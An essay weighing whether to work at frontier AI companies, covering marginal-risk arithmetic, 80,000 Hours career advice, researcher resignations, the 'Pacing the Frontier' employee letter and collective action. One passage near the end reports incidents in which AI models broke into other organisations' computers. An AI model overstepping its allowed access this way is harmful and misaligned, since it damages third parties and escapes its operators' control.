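The excuse is more tempting when the dangers overlap. Suppose three companies each have an independent 50% chance of building dangerously powerful AI, and that if at least one succeeds, there is a 20% chance of catastrophe. The risk is 10% with one company, 15% with two and 17.5% with three. Each company can truthfully say it adds only 2.5 percentage points to the risk the other two would create anyway. But if each counts only its own addition, together they account for 7.5 points and leave out the other 10. The village shoppers were in the same position, since each could say the farmer would rear 100 birds without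 her.

Critics also point out that a company can make its marginal risk as small as it likes by taking smaller steps. Suppose a rule allows any release that raises the risk by no more than 0.1 points above existing models. After 100 releases, the risk could be 10 points higher even though every company had obeyed the rule. Ten companies could reach that total with only ten releases each.

The best reply is that by stopping, a company removes only the risk it adds. If one of the three companies stops and the others carry on, the risk falls by 2.5 points, not the full 17.5. If that company could instead reduce the total risk by 3 points by staying in business and sharing safety methods, it would do more good by staying.

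This reply is correct about what one company can achieve alone, but it doesn't make 2.5 points acceptable. A 2.5% chance of killing eight billion people is 200 million expected deaths. The company can also try to persuade the other two to stop, and an agreement among all three would remove the whole 17.5 points.

### Should anyone take these jobs?

Many people who join AI companies would say that they are reducing the danger, not just adding little to it. Remmelt Ellen disputes this even for safety researchers. In *Why I think it's net harmful to do technical safety research*, he gives four reasons why their work at companies such as OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic does more harm than good:

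1. Engineers are making models more complex and connecting them to more of the outside world, and safety researchers can't keep up.
2. Methods for inspecting and controlling models also help companies to sell them, and research on dangerous abilities can give other people ideas.
3. Under competitive pressure, managers can move safety staff to work they never agreed to do.
4. A visible safety team helps the company to recruit idealists, lobby politicians and reassure customers.

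One commenter replied that if a safety-minded person declines the job, somebody less skilled and less concerned will take it, and the team will still reassure customers but do worse research. The commenter would also take capabilities jobs, since colleagues may find it harder to dismiss a worried engineer than someone whose job is to worry about safety. Ellen would rather see less talented people join. He thinks that if organisations that give career advice stopped recommending these companies, a whole community would realise that it might need to restrict the companies' work. The two are partly considering different choices, since the commenter asks what one applicant should do if the others don't change their minds, while Ellen wants many applicants to do so together.

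One of the organisations he criticises is 80,000 Hours, a charity that advises people on careers that do good. Its article *Should you work at a frontier AI company?* (2023, substantially updated August 2024) says the answer depends on the role. The charity recommends some jobs in safety research, information security, and policies for releasing models safely, even at a company that is making the world more dangerous overall. It thinks the great majority of other jobs, including sales and human resources, speed up dangerous AI, and it advises people to avoid these jobs unless they trust the company's leaders enough to feel "awesome" about it. Among technical jobs, it thinks training larger models speeds things up most and building applications does so less.

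In its original review, 80,000 Hours said that many capabilities jobs, especially junior ones, would not be harmful and might be beneficial. *Should you work at a frontier AI company?* (80000_Hours and Koehler 2024) explains that events over the following year made the charity more concerned about these jobs. In its current review, the charity also rejects the excuse that somebody else would do the work. A company usually offers a job to the person it expects to do it best, so if the work is harmful, the runner-up would probably do less harm. 80,000 Hours adds that, by common sense, we have a strong reason not to do harmful work ourselves, even if someone else would do it.

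A commenter on the original review compared deciding whether to work at an AI company to deciding whether to join the Manhattan Project after a physicist had calculated a 10% chance that the first atomic bomb would ignite the atmosphere. 80,000 Hours replied that a careful AI company, unlike the bomb project, has a good chance of substantially reducing the risk of extinction. This is a reason to join only if the company is careful and can stay careful while competing with others.

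An Anthropic employee who works on capabilities thinks the work lowers the risk of extinction on balance, but sees about a 25% chance that it is immensely harmful. If the other 75% is the chance that the work helps, it is worth doing only if the harm in the bad case is less than three times the benefit in the good case. If the work would lower the risk by one in a million in the good case and raise it by five in a million in the bad case, the employee should quit, even though the work would probably lower the risk. The employee also thinks capabilities work at other AI companies is probably quite bad for the world, so the argument can't justify most jobs in the industry.

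### Leaving and joining

Several researchers have spoken publicly about why they left, including two in February 2026, according to Entrepreneur's *AI Researchers Are Quitting OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026). Mrinank Sharma, who led Anthropic's Safeguards Research team, warned that the world was in peril and said he had seen how hard it was to let values govern actions, but he didn't say exactly why he was leaving. Zoë Hitzig left OpenAI over its advertising plans and ChatGPT's potential to manipulate users.

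Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic in September attracted far more attention. He had spent three years at OpenAI and Anthropic working on pretraining, the stage that gives a model most of its basic knowledge. *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* (Nolan, 2026) reports that he thinks OpenAI's staff haven't fully grasped what is at stake. He thinks Anthropic's staff have grasped it, but are racing to build superhuman AI first because they don't trust any rival to be as responsible. Two senior Anthropic researchers publicly supported him. One, Evan Hubinger, put the chance that AI kills everyone within the next decade at more than 10% and said the company had no plan yet for making superhuman AI safe.

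People on either side of the argument about safety jobs can cite their support. Hubinger's warning carried weight because he leads research inside the company, and he could give it without resigning. But employing him and colleagues who share his views has not stopped Anthropic from building more powerful models.

Joe Carlsmith is also very worried, but he made the opposite choice from Coxon. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* (Carlsmith 2025), he says he is leaving a charitable funder to help design Claude's character. He puts the chance that AI will destroy humanity's future at 10% or more. He thinks no private company should be able to impose such a risk, that no company has an adequate plan, and that the benefits of building superhuman AI don't currently justify the danger. He wants governments and companies to prevent anyone from building it until people know far more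 about doing so safely.

Carlsmith and Coxon can both be right if a researcher's effect depends on their role. Coxon's work made models more capable, whereas Carlsmith's is meant to make a model behave better. But Carlsmith still has to believe that his work does more to improve safety than to speed up the race.

A commenter asked why Carlsmith would accept shares in Anthropic, since he could lose a fortune if he concluded that a model was too dangerous to release. Carlsmith acknowledged the conflict of interest. He had decided to take the shares for now, partly to have more to donate and partly for his own freedom and security, and to keep his spending low enough that he could afford to leave. 80,000 Hours similarly advises employees to keep savings, friends and sources of information outside the company, so that they can still recognise when they should quit and are able to do it.

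Anthropic can largely replace Coxon's work, so his departure probably slowed AI very little. His warning could matter much more. His posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, according to The Times of Israel's *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about dangers of AI development* (2026). But we shouldn't credit him with the statement by OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, that he expected AI developers to slow down voluntarily. Pachocki said this the day before Coxon resigned, according to The National's *'AI could kill us all'* (2026).

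Coxon also urged other researchers to use the moment to "call for different conditions". Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic researcher quits over 'irresponsible' AI race* reports that these might include agreements between rival companies to limit their pace, or a temporary industry-wide ban on some advances. One person who resigns can't bring about either alone.

### What changes when researchers act together

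In the illustrative field of 10,000 researchers, one person leaving for five years delayed AI by about 1.75 hours, assuming nobody replaced them. Under the same assumptions, 1,000 people leaving would delay it by about 75 days, only slightly more than 1,000 times as long. So if we count only the lost labour, each departure causes about the same delay whether people leave alone or in a large group.

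A large group of researchers is harder to replace than one. A company with many good applicants can soon fill one vacancy, but it can't quickly find 1,000 experts. If other people would do four-fifths of the work of one researcher who left, but only half the work of 1,000 who left together, the company would lose a fifth of the work in the first case and half in the second. Each departure would then have two and a half times as much effect in the group.

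Employees can also press for an agreement that binds every company. In the three-company example, one company stopping alone reduces the risk by 2.5 points, while an agreement reduces it by 17.5. Staff who raised the chance of an agreement by 15 percentage points would therefore do slightly more good than staff who shut down their own company.

Companies have trouble reaching such an agreement by themselves. Each might prefer that they all slow down rather than that none does, but each gains most commercially if it carries on while its rivals slow down. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares this to the prisoner's dilemma, in which two people each do what is best for themselves and both end up worse off than if they had cooperated. Holden Karnofsky, speaking for himself and not for Anthropic, describes the same problem in an interview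 quoted in the comments on Carlsmith's essay. He says that if he ran a company and couldn't tell whether its AI was dangerous, his decision to pause would depend largely on whether a pause might lead other companies and governments to act, or whether they would laugh and continue the race.

An open letter can help by showing people how many others agree with them. Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees signed one when the Pentagon wanted AI companies to drop their limits on military use. According to TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter*, they claimed that officials were trying to make each company fear that the others would give in, and said this would work only if "none of us know where the others stand".

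### "Pacing the Frontier"

On 28 July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published a letter called "Pacing the Frontier". It had 1,134 signatures at launch, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*, and more than 1,300 by early September. The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and political tools for deliberately controlling the pace of automated AI development. They didn't ask for an immediate slowdown or promise to refuse any work.

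The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reports a count made on the first evening in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* (thezvi):

| Company | Signatures | Staff listed on LinkedIn | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 546 | 5,567 | 9.8% |
| OpenAI | 350 | 10,473 | 3.3% |
| Google and DeepMind | 199 | 10,219 | 1.9% |

The signatories included Pachocki and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed the letter, and Sam Altman said OpenAI had helped with its wording. Employees therefore risked much less by signing than they would have by opposing their managers. The letter is good evidence that many insiders are worried, but it doesn't show that staff can force an unwilling company to change.

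Sceptics suspect that such appeals are meant to advertise powerful products or to win regulations that keep out competitors. O'Callahan (2026), in *Thoughts on 'Pacing The Frontier'*, says he signed the letter simply because he agreed with it, and that everyone he knows who signed it is sincere. Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, thinks instead that the letter greatly understates the danger, and says that if engineers disagreed this much about whether a bridge would collapse, officials would close it immediately. Mowshowitz would have preferred stronger wording in places, but thinks the letter would then have lost some of its most important signatures.

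Signing an open letter takes a few minutes, so it doesn't need to achieve much to be worthwhile. But it may not offset the harm done by the signatory's job. Suppose that 1,200 signatures together raise the chance of an international agreement by one percentage point, and that the agreement would lower the chance of extinction by one percentage point. The letter would then save 800,000 lives in expectation, or about 670 per signature. The capabilities researcher in the earlier example caused 3,200 expected deaths over five years. One more signature on a letter that already has 1,200 would probably add less than the average.

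Politicians and executives took up the theme over the next six weeks. On 4 September, the politicians who led the writing of three state AI safety laws called on the companies to work together to prevent a catastrophe, in a letter published by the New York State Assembly (2026). Senator Bernie Sanders said he would introduce a bill to pause AI development and ban superhuman AI. Altman told his staff that OpenAI might slow its most advanced work, perhaps together with other companies, though some might not agree, according to Mint's *Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon quits over AI safety*.

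OpenAI and Anthropic also paused some training. Nolan attributes this partly to employees' growing alarm, but the companies were also investigating incidents in which their models had broken into other organisations' computers. Support for slowing down had grown, but the race continued, and OpenAI said that on 28 August it had started training a model significantly more powerful than any it had released.

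### Researchers and consumers

Researchers have several advantages over consumers who boycott a chatbot. OpenAI has over 50 million subscribers but only about 10,500 employees, so one employee is nearly 5,000 times as large a share of the workforce as one subscriber is of the customers. A campaign would have to persuade only about 1,050 people to win over a tenth of the staff, compared with over five million for a tenth of the subscribers. Many of the staff also already know one another.

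| | Consumers | Researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Number | Tens of millions of subscribers | Some of the roughly 26,000 staff at three leading developers |
| Skill | One customer's $20 is worth as much as another's | Years of training make the best people hard to replace |
| Knowledge | What companies and journalists publish | Unreleased models and internal tests |
| Bargaining power | Lost revenue and bad publicity | Delays, loss of expertise and credible warnings |
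| Cost of leaving | A few minutes and a less familiar product | A salary, shares and influence inside the company |

Researchers can't always disclose what they know. In 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic wrote that they were among the few people who could hold the companies to account, but that confidentiality agreements stopped them from speaking, The Hill reported. Until that May, OpenAI had used financial incentives to get departing staff to promise not to criticise it.

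Brookings' *Researchers United?*, an article by a venture capitalist who invests in AI, argues that researchers have unusual power because they are scarce. An expert told the writer that perhaps 100 people in the world knew how to build one of the most advanced models, though the number had since grown. The writer suggests that staff could elect a member of the company's board or form a works council, a body of employees that advises management. The council could insist on safety procedures without anyone having to resign. But the writer accepts that executives would still control the budget and a single employee may not be able to stop a dangerous release.

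Employees showed this power most clearly in 2023, when OpenAI's board dismissed Altman for alleged dishonesty, many employees threatened to leave, and he soon returned. This shows that researchers can overrule a board, but they did it to restore their chief executive, not to make AI safer. A representative elected by the staff might also oppose a slowdown, since many employees own shares that could lose value. Only about 4% of the staff counted at the three companies had signed "Pacing the Frontier" by the first evening, even with their employers' approval.

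Consumers rarely have this conflict of interest, and they are more like the people AI will affect. Matuschak thinks a small group, mostly in San Francisco, makes decisions for everyone else. A works council would give more members of that group a say, but it wouldn't represent the artist or call-centre worker who might lose a job.

Researchers may also lose their advantage over consumers. 80,000 Hours' *What should you do next?* tells employees of AI companies that their influence "may disappear soon". Automation is one likely reason, since Claude already leads about a quarter of Anthropic's research and development. If a company could do its research almost entirely with AI, a strike by researchers would do it little harm, but it would still need customers.
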